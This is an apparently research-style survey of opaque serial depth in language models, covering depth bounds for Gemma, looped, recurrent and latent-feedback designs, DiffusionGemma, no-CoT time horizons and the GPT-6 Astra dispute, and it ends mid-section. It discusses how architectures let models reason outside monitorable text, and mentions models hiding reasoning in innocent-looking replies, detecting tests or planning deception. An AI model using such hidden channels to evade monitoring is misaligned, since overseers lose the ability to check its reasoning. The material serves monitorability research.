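In the 1B model, 22 of the 26 layers attend only to a window of 512 tokens and take 169 steps each. The other four attend to the whole context and take 181 steps each when the context is full. Turning tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into scores at the end takes another 48 steps. Doubling the context adds only eight steps, so the total depends far more on the number of layers than on the length of the text.

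These figures are upper bounds because finding the shallowest possible circuit is intractable. Any circuit that computes the same function sets an upper bound on the depth, but a shallower one might exist. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates a bound from a model's code in seconds. It misses some shortcuts that a person would take, and its figures for Gemma 3 are 27% to 29% higher than those calculated by hand.

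Loose bounds make it hard to compare designs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ran their program on a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters and got a bound of 4,096, against 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They concluded that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than dense ones, but the one they tested also had 20 fewer layers than Gemma and a context of only 512 tokens. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) got the opposite ranking when they applied the same program to Gemma 4 in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*. The bound was 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts version with 26 billion parameters and 13,750 for the dense version with 31 billion.

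Even an exact depth wouldn't measure reasoning ability. Of the 169 steps in one of the 1B model's layers, 71 are for attention, 28 for the feed-forward network, 68 for four rescalings of the vectors, and two for adding results. The rescalings mainly keep the vectors at a manageable size, yet they account for two fifths of the layer's depth. A copy of Gemma with random weights would have the same bound as the trained model. Huginn applied 68 layers to each two-operation sum but got only 19% of them right without written steps.

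The bound is useful as a ceiling, because if a task needs more dependent steps than the depth allows, the model has to write some of them down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning in a world with random events. In its general form, this problem is as hard as any in P, so under the usual conjectures low-depth circuits can't solve it. But that result is about problems of growing size, so it can't be used to work out how long a plan has to be before 4,490 steps are too few.

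### How depth grows in other designs

In a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of D numbers and T tokens, each layer adds up numbers along a vector, which takes about log D steps, and across the positions, which takes about log T steps. The opaque serial depth is therefore O(L(log T + log D)), where O leaves out constant factors.

In a looped transformer, a block of k layers that runs r times has the same longest path as k × r separate layers, as long as each loop reads only what the same loop stored at earlier tokens. The block's depth is therefore O(rk(log T + log D)). Looping multiplies the model's depth by r if the whole stack repeats, as in Ouro, and by less if some layers run only once. Huginn has eight distinct layers and applies 132 layers in total when it runs 32 loops, so its factor is about 16.5.

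Older recurrent networks carry a state from each token to the next without writing it down. A path of computation can therefore move right through all T tokens as well as up through L layers, so the serial depth is O((L + T) log D). This holds even if the model outputs a readable token at every position, because the state doesn't have to pass through the text.

Some modern recurrent layers are much shallower than this formula suggests. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, point out that in Mamba, a well-known recurrent design, a parallel calculation can replace the token-by-token one. As with permutations, two consecutive updates combine into a single update of the same kind. For example, if one token's update halves the state and adds 1, and the next token's halves it and adds 3, together they take a quarter of the state and add 3.5.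 Neighbouring updates can therefore combine in a tree, so the depth grows only with the logarithm of the number of tokens.

Continuous latent thought uses vectors instead of text for the intermediate steps. Coconut, a design from Meta, feeds the last layer's vector back in as the next input instead of a token. If nobody can read these vectors, a model that takes C such steps before answering has an opaque serial depth of O(CL(log T + log D)).

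The next table compares the four designs for L = 32, D = 4,096 and T = 4,096. The figures omit constant factors, which differ between designs, so only the large gaps are meaningful.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L(log T + log D) | 768 |
| Whole stack looped four times | 4L(log T + log D) | 3,072 |
| Recurrent across tokens | (L + T) log D | 49,536 |
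| 1,000 continuous thoughts | 1,000 × L(log T + log D) | 768,000 |

If a model could reread and rewrite a store of vectors across conversations, there would be no limit on the serial work it could do without passing through readable tokens, because each rewrite could build on all the earlier ones.

### The full-bandwidth transformer

A model can also write ordinary text while passing a vector back alongside it. In *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained models with a billion parameters to do this. After the model picks a token, one matrix transforms the top-layer vector that produced it, and a second matrix turns the token's own vector into a list of gates between 0 and 1. The transformed vector is multiplied by the gates, entry by entry, to give the next input. If an entry of the transformed vector is 6 and its gate is 0.5, the bottom layer receives 3 for that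 entry.

Wang and colleagues write that this feedback adds no serial depth to generation in the asymptotic sense. That is true of the total, because writing T tokens with L layers makes a chain of about T × L layer steps with or without the feedback. But the chain in a standard model passes through a readable token after every L steps, while with the feedback it can bypass every readable token. For their 24-layer model and an answer of 467 tokens, the longest chain without a readable token grows from 24 layer steps to 11,208.

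Computing the feedback exactly would require processing each text one token at a time during training. Wang and colleagues instead run the whole text through the model in parallel two or three times, feeding each pass's top-layer vectors into the next pass, shifted one position to the right. Most of their runs used ordinary single passes for the first 75% of training. With three passes, a vector can influence inputs up to two tokens later, so training covers only very short chains of feedback. The trained models still stayed stable over hundreds of generated tokens.

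One of their side experiments suggests that the model uses little of its available depth. They took four answers to mathematics problems, averaging 420 tokens, and tried to rebuild the KV cache from the text alone. Three parallel passes reproduced the keys and values to within about 1.2% and predicted the same next token at 99.88% of positions. Much of this error comes from rounding, since even a pass that used the recorded vectors was off by about 1%. At least on these answers, a computation three forward passes deep can therefore replace one nominally 420 passes deep. A larger model, or one trained with reinforcement learning on long problems with the feedback switched on, might depend on much longer chains.

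A model that can carry intermediate results in a vector should need to write less, but the evidence for this is mixed. Without worked examples in the prompt, the base models often wrote shorter solutions with feedback than under ordinary decoding. When asked for the last nonzero digit of 137/500, one model wrote out the division at length under ordinary decoding but wrote 0.274 directly with feedback. In the main benchmark runs, feedback reduced the median length only from 486 to 467 tokens on MATH-500 and from 231 to 224 on GSM8K, and increased it from 96 to 108 on the programming test HumanEval.

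Reasoning length fell by less after instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues suspect that the tuning examples came from models that had to write everything down, and so taught their model to do the same. The August abstract of *Full-bandwidth transformer* claimed shorter reasoning "at equal or better accuracy", but the current version limits the claim to cases without such examples.

The design is clearly attractive to developers even if it doesn't shorten the text. With the same weights, switching on the feedback raised one instruction-tuned model's MATH-500 score from 45.4% to 49.0% and slowed generation by only about 2%. Wang and colleagues warn that the feedback makes chains of thought harder to monitor, and suggest tools that read the vectors directly.

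Others have extended the idea in *Attention Latent Feedback* (November 2026), which lets a layer draw on its own output and that of every higher layer at the previous token. Information can therefore return to lower layers by many routes instead of one.

### DiffusionGemma and what counts as readable

All these figures depend on which nodes are counted as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. The first is to test whether people, or a language model in their place, can answer questions about the model's reasoning from those nodes alone. The second is to look at how the nodes were trained, because text trained to resemble human writing is probably readable and vectors trained only to be useful probably aren't.

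DiffusionGemma, a Google model from 2026, shows how much the calculation depends on the decision. It starts with a block of random tokens, called a canvas, and revises all of them at once in a series of denoising steps, rather than writing from left to right. Each step passes on the current tokens and, for each position, an average of token vectors weighted by the model's predictions. If the model gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 30% at some position, the vector there is 0.7 times the vector for "cat" plus 0.3 times the vector for "dog".

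If the averages count as unreadable, a path can run through all the denoising steps. Engels and colleagues calculated a bound of 608,016 for 48 steps, 28.6 times the matching Gemma 4 model's 21,235. If the averages count as readable, every step ends the path and the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, so the larger bound typically falls to about a third of its 48-step value.

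They then tested which figure is fairer. At every step, they removed from the averages the information about which tokens had a probability below 3%. Scores on programming, mathematics and science tests didn't fall, so the model doesn't need that information. On 800 prompts from real users, more than 85% of the remaining tokens, even in the first steps, matched the final token at that position or one up to ten places away, or were close to it in meaning. The averages are therefore mostly guesses at the final text.

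Monitors were also about as good at inferring facts about a model's behaviour from its text with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4. This comparison slightly favours diffusion, because long answers take many canvases, and between canvases DiffusionGemma reasons through finished text as any other model does.

Within a canvas, the final text can leave out a step that the answer depended on. Engels and colleagues asked the model to continue a number sequence and to write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. In one run, it first wrote the 3, used it to work out the later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". A reader would see the 3 only in the intermediate canvases, and even those don't always show the reasoning. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one canvas contains "The answer is 8" and the next contains "The answer is 7", which shows that the guess changed but not why.

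For DiffusionGemma as it is, 1.1 seems closer to the truth than 28.6. Engels and colleagues don't expect this to hold for every future model of this kind. DiffusionGemma's design keeps the averages close to ordinary token vectors, and extensive reinforcement learning on final answers could teach a model to put other information into the averages.

### A definition that works before training

A developer deciding which model to build can't run such tests, because the model doesn't exist yet. Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote a definition that needs only the architecture, the training plan and the way the model will run. They call readable nodes "natural-language-rooted" and require four things of them:

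- Pretraining must have taught the model to produce human-understandable material at these nodes, such as text, code or images.
- The nodes may output only tokens whose meaning comes from that training. Vectors, mixtures of tokens and newly invented tokens don't qualify.
- Nobody may have changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a code for some other kind of data.
- Training may not send gradients back through the tokens from later computation.

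The third condition closes a loophole. A developer could train one network to turn activations into long passages of text and another to turn the text back into activations, then put this pair between two runs of a model. The text between the runs would look like language but could be an arbitrary encoding of the activations. Sheffield and colleagues therefore count the whole chain as unreadable.

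Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard a chain of thought made of weighted token mixtures as readable, since it still consists of tokens and the training is unchanged. Sheffield and colleagues disagree, because such mixtures never appear in an ordinary language model's pretraining and have no clear counterpart in human language. By their rule, DiffusionGemma has a high depth. The test by Engels and colleagues is better evidence about that model, but researchers can apply the rule before spending money on training.

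The definition places strict requirements on a model's architecture but few on the text itself. Tokens still count as readable even if reinforcement learning turns the chain of thought into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation in order to calculate the depth in advance, and they want developers to measure monitorability separately.

Their circuits are also less restricted. A gate can apply any function to two 32-bit numbers and output a third, and a circuit may have up to 10²⁶ gates. Gemma's activations take up 16 bits, so two fit on each wire, and the first round of an addition can combine four numbers instead of two. Some of the rescaling can also happen in parallel with other work. These differences lower the bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954, although the network is the same, so figures from different methods are not comparable. Sheffield and colleagues suggest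 reporting the depth of a model with a secret design as a multiple of a public model's depth, using the same method for both.

For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a context of S tokens, they give this approximation, with both logarithms rounded up:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

For Gemma 3 1B it gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to the detailed count. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, while doubling the width adds only four steps per layer, or about 5% for this model.

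Among open-weight models that reason in written text, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000. Depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters, so doubling it takes about 16 times as many active parameters. If training computation keeps growing at its recent rate, they expect depth to double every three to four years, whereas running the whole stack of layers twice would double it immediately.

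However, a looped model needn't be deep by current standards. Nanbeige4.2-3B applies 44 layers per token, fewer than the 62 of Gemma 3 27B. Vector feedback between tokens adds far more depth. By the approximation above, one pass through Wang and colleagues' 24-layer model has a depth of about 1,800, so ten tokens of feedback would make it deeper than every open-weight model on Sheffield and colleagues' list.

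Two models stand out for their depth per layer. Kimi-K3 uses recurrent layers that are somewhat harder to run in parallel than Mamba's, and Sheffield and colleagues consider its extra depth a mild concern. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stands out because of a normalisation procedure that runs twice in each of its 61 layers and takes about 100 steps each time, for a total of about 12,200. The procedure works on only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned parameters, so it can't carry out hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this result a flaw in their definition and would like a version that gives less weight to long chains of trivial arithmetic.

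### When loops share a cache

The formula for looped models holds only if each loop reads what the same loop stored at earlier tokens. Some memory-saving methods break this condition. Huginn, for example, can store its keys and values in a few slots that later loops overwrite.

Take a model with four loops and two slots. Loops 1 and 2 fill the slots, then loop 3 overwrites the first and loop 4 the second. At the next token, loop 1 looks in the first slot and finds the results of loop 3. Information can then take this route:

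token 1, loop 3 → token 2, loop 1 → token 2, loop 3 → token 3, loop 1 → token 3, loop 3 → …

Each arrow to a new token goes from a late loop back to an early one. A standard transformer can take this downward step only through written text. Every token adds two loops to the chain, whatever its text, although no single token runs more than four. Even a dot would add two loops here, whereas a row of dots adds no depth in an ordinary transformer.

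Whether sharing has this effect depends on which loop's results the cache keeps. The table shows the longest unreadable chain for a model with four loops that writes 1,000 tokens.

| Results kept for earlier tokens | What loop 1 reads at a new token | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|
| Every loop's, separately | Loop 1 | 4 loops |
| Only the first loop's | Loop 1 | 4 loops |
| Two slots, overwritten in turn | Loop 3 | 2,002 loops |
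| Only the last loop's | Loop 4 | 3,001 loops |

One version of Mixture-of-Recursions keeps only the first loop's results, which leaves the limit on depth in place. Ouro can generate text with only the last loop's results, which removes the limit. Doing so barely changed its score on GSM8K and cuts the cache for generated text to a quarter of its size, so developers have a practical reason to choose this arrangement. Huginn and Ouro used a shared cache only after training, so neither model has had a chance to learn to reason through it. A model trained with a shared cache from the start could learn to do so.

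Attention can also carry information back to the bottom of the stack in other designs where direct feedback stops. *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) adds positions for continuous thoughts after each written token and feeds the last thought's vector into the computation for the next token. It contrasts this with PonderLM-2, where the direct chain of feedback ends at the thought. But the input at a thought position in PonderLM-2 is a top-layer vector, and the first layer at the next token can attend to that position. The vector can therefore return to the bottom of the stack, and the chain of unreadable serial steps can still grow with every token.

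Sheffield and colleagues agree that when loops at different depths share a cache, opaque depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens. A cap on loops per token therefore doesn't establish a limit on hidden depth over a whole answer unless the developer also discloses how the cache works. Statements about depth have the same problem. For example, OpenAI's statement that the depth of GPT-6 Astra's computation graph is within a factor of two of GPT-4's could refer to one token or to everything the model computes before it finishes.

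## What current models solve without written reasoning

Depth calculations give an upper bound on how much a model could compute between readable tokens, but a trained model may use only a small part of that depth. To find out how much it uses, researchers give it problems and have it answer without writing out any reasoning. A correct answer comes either from computation inside the forward passes or from a shortcut, such as an answer memorized in training.

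### Keeping a model from writing its steps

Telling older models to answer directly and capping the length of their replies is enough to prevent written reasoning. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) limited three open models to 32 tokens on school mathematics and multiple-choice questions, compared with 2,048 tokens when they could reason in writing. Reasoning models are harder to stop because they are trained to write a chain of thought before they reply. Testers turn down the reasoning setting, forbid planning in the prompt and check how many reasoning tokens the developer's interface reports. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's model with a prompt that forbade scratch work and asked for the final answer as the first token, and the interface reported no reasoning tokens.

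A reply without written reasoning can still take several forward passes, one per token, so a 32-token answer allows up to 32 in a row. The extra passes help little on most questions because the tokens have to state the answer. For example, a model that multiplies 48 by 57 and writes 2,736 one digit at a time needs a good estimate of the product before it can write the 2, so only the later digits benefit from the extra passes.

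Writing code directly is already a bit like writing a chain of thought, because a program gives the model much more room and each line can define a result that the next line uses. Kurtulush allowed 256 tokens for programming problems and doesn't treat that test as a clean comparison.

*What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) tests models that answer in a single pass, on decisions sorted by how much written reasoning another model, Qwen3.8-27B, needs to get them right. The one-pass models made most of their errors on the decisions that need reasoning. Open models with 27 billion parameters got 62% to 70% of those right, and models with 4 and 9 billion got 53% to 60%. Training a network to reason in writing doesn't seem to improve its single-pass answers, at least at 9 billion parameters, where the one-pass model scored 90.1% on the full set of real tasks whether or not the network it was built on had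 been through that training.

### Accuracy as the steps add up

Kurtulush compared direct answers with written reasoning on 800 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 800 harder problems from MATH. Written reasoning raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points in all three models. On MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge, it added less than five points.

The difference grows with the length of the calculation. The table shows results for the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B. Step counts come from the worked solutions in GSM8K and from a rough count of equations in MATH.

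| Steps | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, written | MATH, direct | MATH, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 97.9% | 45.5% | 88.3% |
| 2 to 3 | 53.8% | 94.8% | 31.0% | 88.4% |
| 4 to 6 | 18.0% | 91.5% | 21.7% | 85.1% |
| 7 or more | 7.1% | 92.9% | 15.4% | 82.7% |

The last row for GSM8K covers only 14 problems, so its 7.1% accuracy is one correct answer. The fall from 53.8% to 18.0% is based on several hundred problems.

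Kurtulush attributes the pattern to a limit on serial computation in one pass. But the model has 64 layers, which leaves more than ten for each step of a six-step problem. It also fails on almost half of the one-step problems, where serial depth can hardly be the obstacle. The model probably has enough layers for these calculations but hasn't learned to divide them among the steps, much as Huginn failed at sums with two operations. Kurtulush also notes that written reasoning gives the model more total computation as well as more serial steps, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

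Models may also succeed without writing because they have memorised the answers. Kurtulush tested this with GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems but keeps the steps. Direct accuracy fell from 39.9% to 30.4% in the 32B model and from 23.1% to 19.2% in the 7B model, and barely changed in Llama 3.1 8B. Kurtulush concludes that memorisation doesn't explain the gap between direct and written answers, which is right, since recalled answers would make that gap smaller. But the 32B model probably did recall some of its direct answers, because its direct score fell by 9.5 points, almost a quarter, while its written score fell by less than four points.

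### Two facts in a row

Recalling one fact and using it to look up another is one of the simplest serial tasks. For example, a model can name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" by recalling that John Lennon performed the song and then that he married Yoko Ono. A correct answer is weak evidence that the model took both steps, because many texts mention the song and Ono together.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) got around this by inventing 693 chains of two facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in a city called Showing." They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on the separate facts in 30 different wordings. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with both direct and step-by-step answers, so that the models could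 learn to combine facts. They then tested the models on the combined questions for the other 243 chains.

The models had learned the separate facts and could combine them if they first wrote down the spouse's name. When they had to answer directly, all four did no better than chance.

Storing the facts in the wrong order of layers could cause such a failure. If the first fact is in layer 20 and the second in layer 10, the model finds Hay too late to look up Hay's birthplace in the same pass. But if facts ended up in random layers, about half the chains would be in the right order, and accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training only the lower layers of Llama on the first facts and only the middle layers on the second, and the model still failed. It also failed when they added a training signal that rewarded representing the intermediate name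 in layer 10.

Models did combine two facts when one of them was real. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B, for example, that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, and then asked who created that language. The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so combining them perfectly would have given a score of about 64%. It scored roughly 20%. Because the person exists only in the fine-tuning data, the model can't have memorised the combined answer and must sometimes have done both lookups internally.

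Nobody knows why a real fact makes such a difference. Balesni and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning teaches a model to represent "Hay" as a word to output, and that the model may not be able to use this form to look up the next fact. But that should also hinder the chain through Scala. Perhaps pretraining stores well-known facts in several layers, so one copy lies above the layer where the first lookup finishes.

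Llama also combined two invented facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. An experimenter who ran only the first test would have concluded that language models can't do two lookups without writing out the steps. Failures on other tests without written reasoning may likewise be due more to how a model learned the material than to its depth.

### Measuring in human time

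Benchmark scores are hard to compare across years, because new models reach the top of the old tests. Time horizons put tasks on a common scale based on how long they take people. A model's no-CoT time horizon is the human working time of tasks that it solves with a 50% success rate without written reasoning. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff summarise *Think Fast*, a June 2026 study that extends earlier work by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. The study covers 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks. The benchmarks include mathematics, programming, factual knowledge, tool use and safety-related tasks such as hiding a message in ordinary text.

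The human times are for someone with a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. Some benchmarks came with measured times, and Ward and colleagues ran small trials for others. For the rest, they gave Claude Opus 4.7 examples of real human times and asked it to estimate the time.

They then fitted a curve to each model's results. If h is the horizon and t is the time a task takes a person, the curve has the form

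success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵃ)

where a sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the rate is always one half. With a = 1, a model with a horizon of three minutes would solve 75% of one-minute tasks and 25% of nine-minute tasks. The analysis first corrects for guessing, so that a multiple-choice test doesn't make a model look better than it is.

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. The 95% interval is wide, from 50 seconds to 62 minutes, mainly because the result depends so much on the choice of benchmarks and the human times. Across all the models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with an interval of 167 to 691 days.

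If every estimated human time were too long by the same factor, the horizons would be too long as well, but the doubling time would not change. The doubling time is therefore more reliable than the three-minute horizon. An error that grew with difficulty would affect both. Ward and colleagues also checked the trend without using human times. They measured each problem's difficulty by the number of tokens that o3-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, used in its shortest successful attempt out of eight. By this measure, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens, and horizons doubled every 437 days.

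That doesn't mean GPT-5.5 performs 1,500 reasoning steps internally, because much of a chain of thought restates the problem or checks earlier work, and a larger model may know a shorter method. The shortest of eight attempts can also include a lucky guess, which makes the problem look easier than it is.

Models have improved much faster with written reasoning. The evaluation organisation METR found that their time horizon on software tasks doubled every 182 days, which multiplies it by about 16 over two years. Without written reasoning, the horizon doubled every 373 days, which multiplies it by about four over the same period. The two studies used different tasks, so the ratio is only approximate. Ward and colleagues say the trends separated after GPT-4 because most of the progress since then has come from reasoning in text.

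They think three minutes might be enough for a single decision, such as whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not for planning a long deception. They describe their figures as a lower bound, because models trained to reason aren't used to answering without it, and a better prompt might improve their results. A model could also hide some reasoning in a reply that looks innocent, which a test with one-token answers can't detect. Factual questions, however, can inflate the figures, because a model can answer them from memory even when a person would need a long time.

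From the trend up to April 2026, they predicted a horizon of about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra seems to have passed the prediction for 2028. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measured Astra's no-CoT horizon on competition mathematics at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. At one doubling every 373 days, that increase would take more than three years. The institute had limited time for the test and warned that the estimate could be too high if Astra's training data included the problems.

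*Think Fast* then ran Astra on 37 of its benchmarks, 31 with short answers and six with longer ones. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, which makes its horizon hard to calculate. A curve can show where success falls to one half only if the tests include enough tasks that are too long for the model. *Think Fast* therefore added ten hypothetical benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them.

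| Short-answer benchmarks used | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| All 31 as they are | 2.5 hours | 60 seconds |
| All 31, plus ten imagined ones | 18.7 minutes | 1.5 minutes |

The estimated horizon was 9.2 minutes without the benchmarks on which Astra's success hardly varied. That is probably too low, because it leaves out most of what Astra does best. With three hypothetical benchmarks, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, the median estimate was 43 minutes. The researchers think the horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes.

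A reader of *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* asked what evidence supports the assumption that Astra would have zero success on the imagined benchmarks. The researchers answered that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, so it would surely fail on longer ones of the same kind. That is plausible for puzzles but much less clear for mathematics or programming, and the upper end of the range depends on whether Astra would fail there too. The horizon at 80% success is only about a minute, and it depends far less on the imagined benchmarks because it falls within the range of the real tasks. Astra can solve some problems that take people half an hour, but it isn't reliable even on those that take two minutes.

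Performance on individual benchmarks shows why. All the figures below are for answers without written reasoning.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-1, abstract grid puzzles | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2, harder grid puzzles | 1% | 55% |
| Lookups in a row, up to ten | 63% | 100% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3% | 15% |

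Astra's horizon, calculated separately for each benchmark, is about 24 minutes in competition mathematics, 1.5 minutes in sudoku and 15 seconds in KenKen. The longest is about 100 times the shortest, which a single number for all three does not show.

Human minutes probably measure different things in competition mathematics and KenKen puzzles. Someone may spend 20 minutes on a competition problem because the first two approaches fail, while a model that recognises the right approach needs only a short calculation. In a KenKen grid, the choice for one cell restricts the others, so even an expert has to try possibilities and backtrack. People do this search quickly, but it is hard to shorten. Time horizons in mathematics may therefore reflect how well a model recognises problems more than how many steps it can do in a row.

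The lookup result is more direct evidence of serial work, but if the entries to look up are in the prompt, doubling can link ten lookups in four rounds instead of ten, as it does for paths in a graph.

Leaked competition problems could explain part of the gain in mathematics, but not the gains in lookups and grid puzzles unless those had leaked too. The researchers also used a different prompt for Astra, which they say helped it answer without reasoning, and took one answer per question instead of eight. These changes weaken the comparison with GPT-5.5, but neither seems large enough to explain a rise from 1% to 55% on ARC-AGI-2. The institute's result for mathematics, 30.9 minutes, also agrees with the researchers' result, as it falls within their interval of 17 to 41 minutes for that benchmark.

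### Filler tokens in a frontier model

Astra benefits from filler tokens, although commercial models of 2023 did not. The same researchers added numbers to the prompt, counting from 1 up to as many as 1,000, and again allowed no written reasoning. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with no filler.

| Filler tokens | Competition mathematics | GPQA Diamond, advanced science questions | Hash task |
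|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +2.1 | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| 50 | +6.5 | +1.1 | +2.2 |
| 100 | +9.5 | +3.7 | +3.9 |
| 500 | +12.4 | +3.7 | +3.7 |
| 1,000 | +11.6 | +2.7 | +4.5 |

Astra started at 77.1% in mathematics, so 500 filler tokens removed more than half of its errors. The filler numbers carry no information about the problem, and the gain rises steadily up to 500 tokens, so the changed prompt wording can't fully explain it. On one benchmark of only 106 questions, about scheming with numerical answers, ten filler tokens lowered the score by 14 points and 500 lowered it by about four. The added instruction may have impaired the model's performance, and the extra positions may have made up for some of the loss.

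Filler tokens add no serial depth in a standard transformer, so the whole gain from them must come from parallel work. The model can use the extra positions to work on different parts of the problem or try several approaches at once, as long as enough layers remain to combine the results at the final token.

In a looped model whose early loops can read the results of late loops at previous tokens, the counting numbers would add serial steps too. The results for Astra don't show whether it is this kind of model. The gain in mathematics stops after 500 tokens, and the hash task, which the researchers class as serial, improved by less than five percentage points from a baseline of 20.4%. Both results are consistent with parallel work, but a model that had the extra depth and never learned to use it could produce the same results.

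The time horizons above come from prompts without filler, so they understate what Astra can do without written reasoning. In normal use, text that could serve the same purpose as filler often follows the question, such as a long document or search results.

### Layers, size and loops

If horizons depend on serial depth, deeper models should have longer ones. Kurtulush's three models show how hard this is to test.

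| Model | Layers | GSM8K, direct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 23.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 39.9% |

The larger Qwen model has 2.3 times as many layers as the smaller one, but also more than four times as many parameters, and either difference could explain its higher score. Llama has slightly more layers than the small Qwen but scores much lower, perhaps because Qwen's training included more mathematics. Isolating the effect of depth would require training deep, narrow models and shallow, wide ones on the same data with the same number of parameters.

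A looped model that runs 30 layers twice could count as having 30 layers or 60. The experiments on small models suggest that 60 is closer for calculations and 30 for stored knowledge. Chains of facts fall in between. The second run can't supply a missing fact, but it solves the problem of order by passing a name found in layer 20 back through layer 10. The *Think Fast* benchmarks include all of these kinds of task, so no single conversion between loops and layers would work for the whole suite.

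Huginn's low scores without written steps suggest that loops also help little if a model hasn't learned to use them. A useful experiment would be to train two versions of a stronger open looped model for the same length of time, one with the loop on and one with it off, then compare their horizons with written reasoning blocked.

GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have the longest known horizons, but their numbers of layers are not public. The rise in horizon from one to the other could therefore come from more depth, more parameters or training that makes better use of the same depth.

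## GPT-6 Astra and the dispute over recurrence

Most of what outsiders know about Astra's architecture comes from one news report and OpenAI's reply to it. At the start of September 2026, about two days before the model's release, The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth. On 3 September, OpenAI published tests in which Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, its July model. The dispute is over whether recurrent depth made the reasoning harder to monitor.

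### The report and OpenAI's reply

The Information described a method like Huginn's and reported that OpenAI limits the looping to keep the chain of thought legible. Kahn (2026) wrote in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that the method reduces the computation each prompt takes and that OpenAI uses it in only part of the model. Looping by itself saves no computation, so any reduction would have to come from using a smaller model or writing fewer tokens.

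A few hours after the report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X in a statement that Raschka reproduces. Pachocki wrote that the depth of the computation graph of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and complained that "confused reporting" could start a race towards models that nobody can monitor. But he also called chain-of-thought monitoring fragile and "trending in a negative direction", for reasons that don't depend on architecture.

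It is unclear whether OpenAI has confirmed that Astra loops. Kahn reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looped transformers, which would confirm it, but the statement that Raschka reproduces doesn't mention loops. Writing the week after the release, Raschka thought it highly likely that Astra uses some form of looping but still called it a rumour. Pachocki promised more details of the architecture. OpenAI revised Astra's system card several times up to 29 September, and the card's training section covers data and reinforcement learning without giving an architecture or a loop count.

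### What a factor of two leaves open

GPT-4's depth isn't public either. If it had 120 layers, a factor of two in either direction would allow anything from 60 to 240 layer applications, and very different designs fit within that range.

| Imagined design for Astra | Layer applications | Within a factor of two of 120? |
|---|---|---|
| 120 distinct layers, no loop | 120 | Yes |
| 60 layers run three times | 180 | Yes |
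| 240 distinct layers, no loop | 240 | Yes |
| 60 layers run eight times | 480 | No |

If Pachocki's statement refers to the most loops Astra can run, it rules out a model that runs dozens of loops through a large stack for every token. But he may have meant only the number of loops it runs now, and only the depth for a single token.

OpenAI's statement also doesn't show how Astra compares with Sol. If Sol is also one of the "present frontier models", then in the extreme case it could have half of GPT-4's depth and Astra twice, which would make Astra four times as deep as Sol. A smaller difference could matter too. The UK AI Security Institute's first measurement put Astra's time horizon without written reasoning at 8.6 times Sol's, or about 3.1 doublings. A rough fit to open-weight models in *Think Fast* associates each doubling with 1.3 times as many layers, so 3.1 doublings would correspond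 to about 2.3 times the depth. The fit has several confounders and is based on models with distinct layers, which probably help more than loops do. Still, OpenAI's statement is compatible with extra depth explaining much of the increase in time horizon from Sol to Astra.

### How OpenAI measured monitorability

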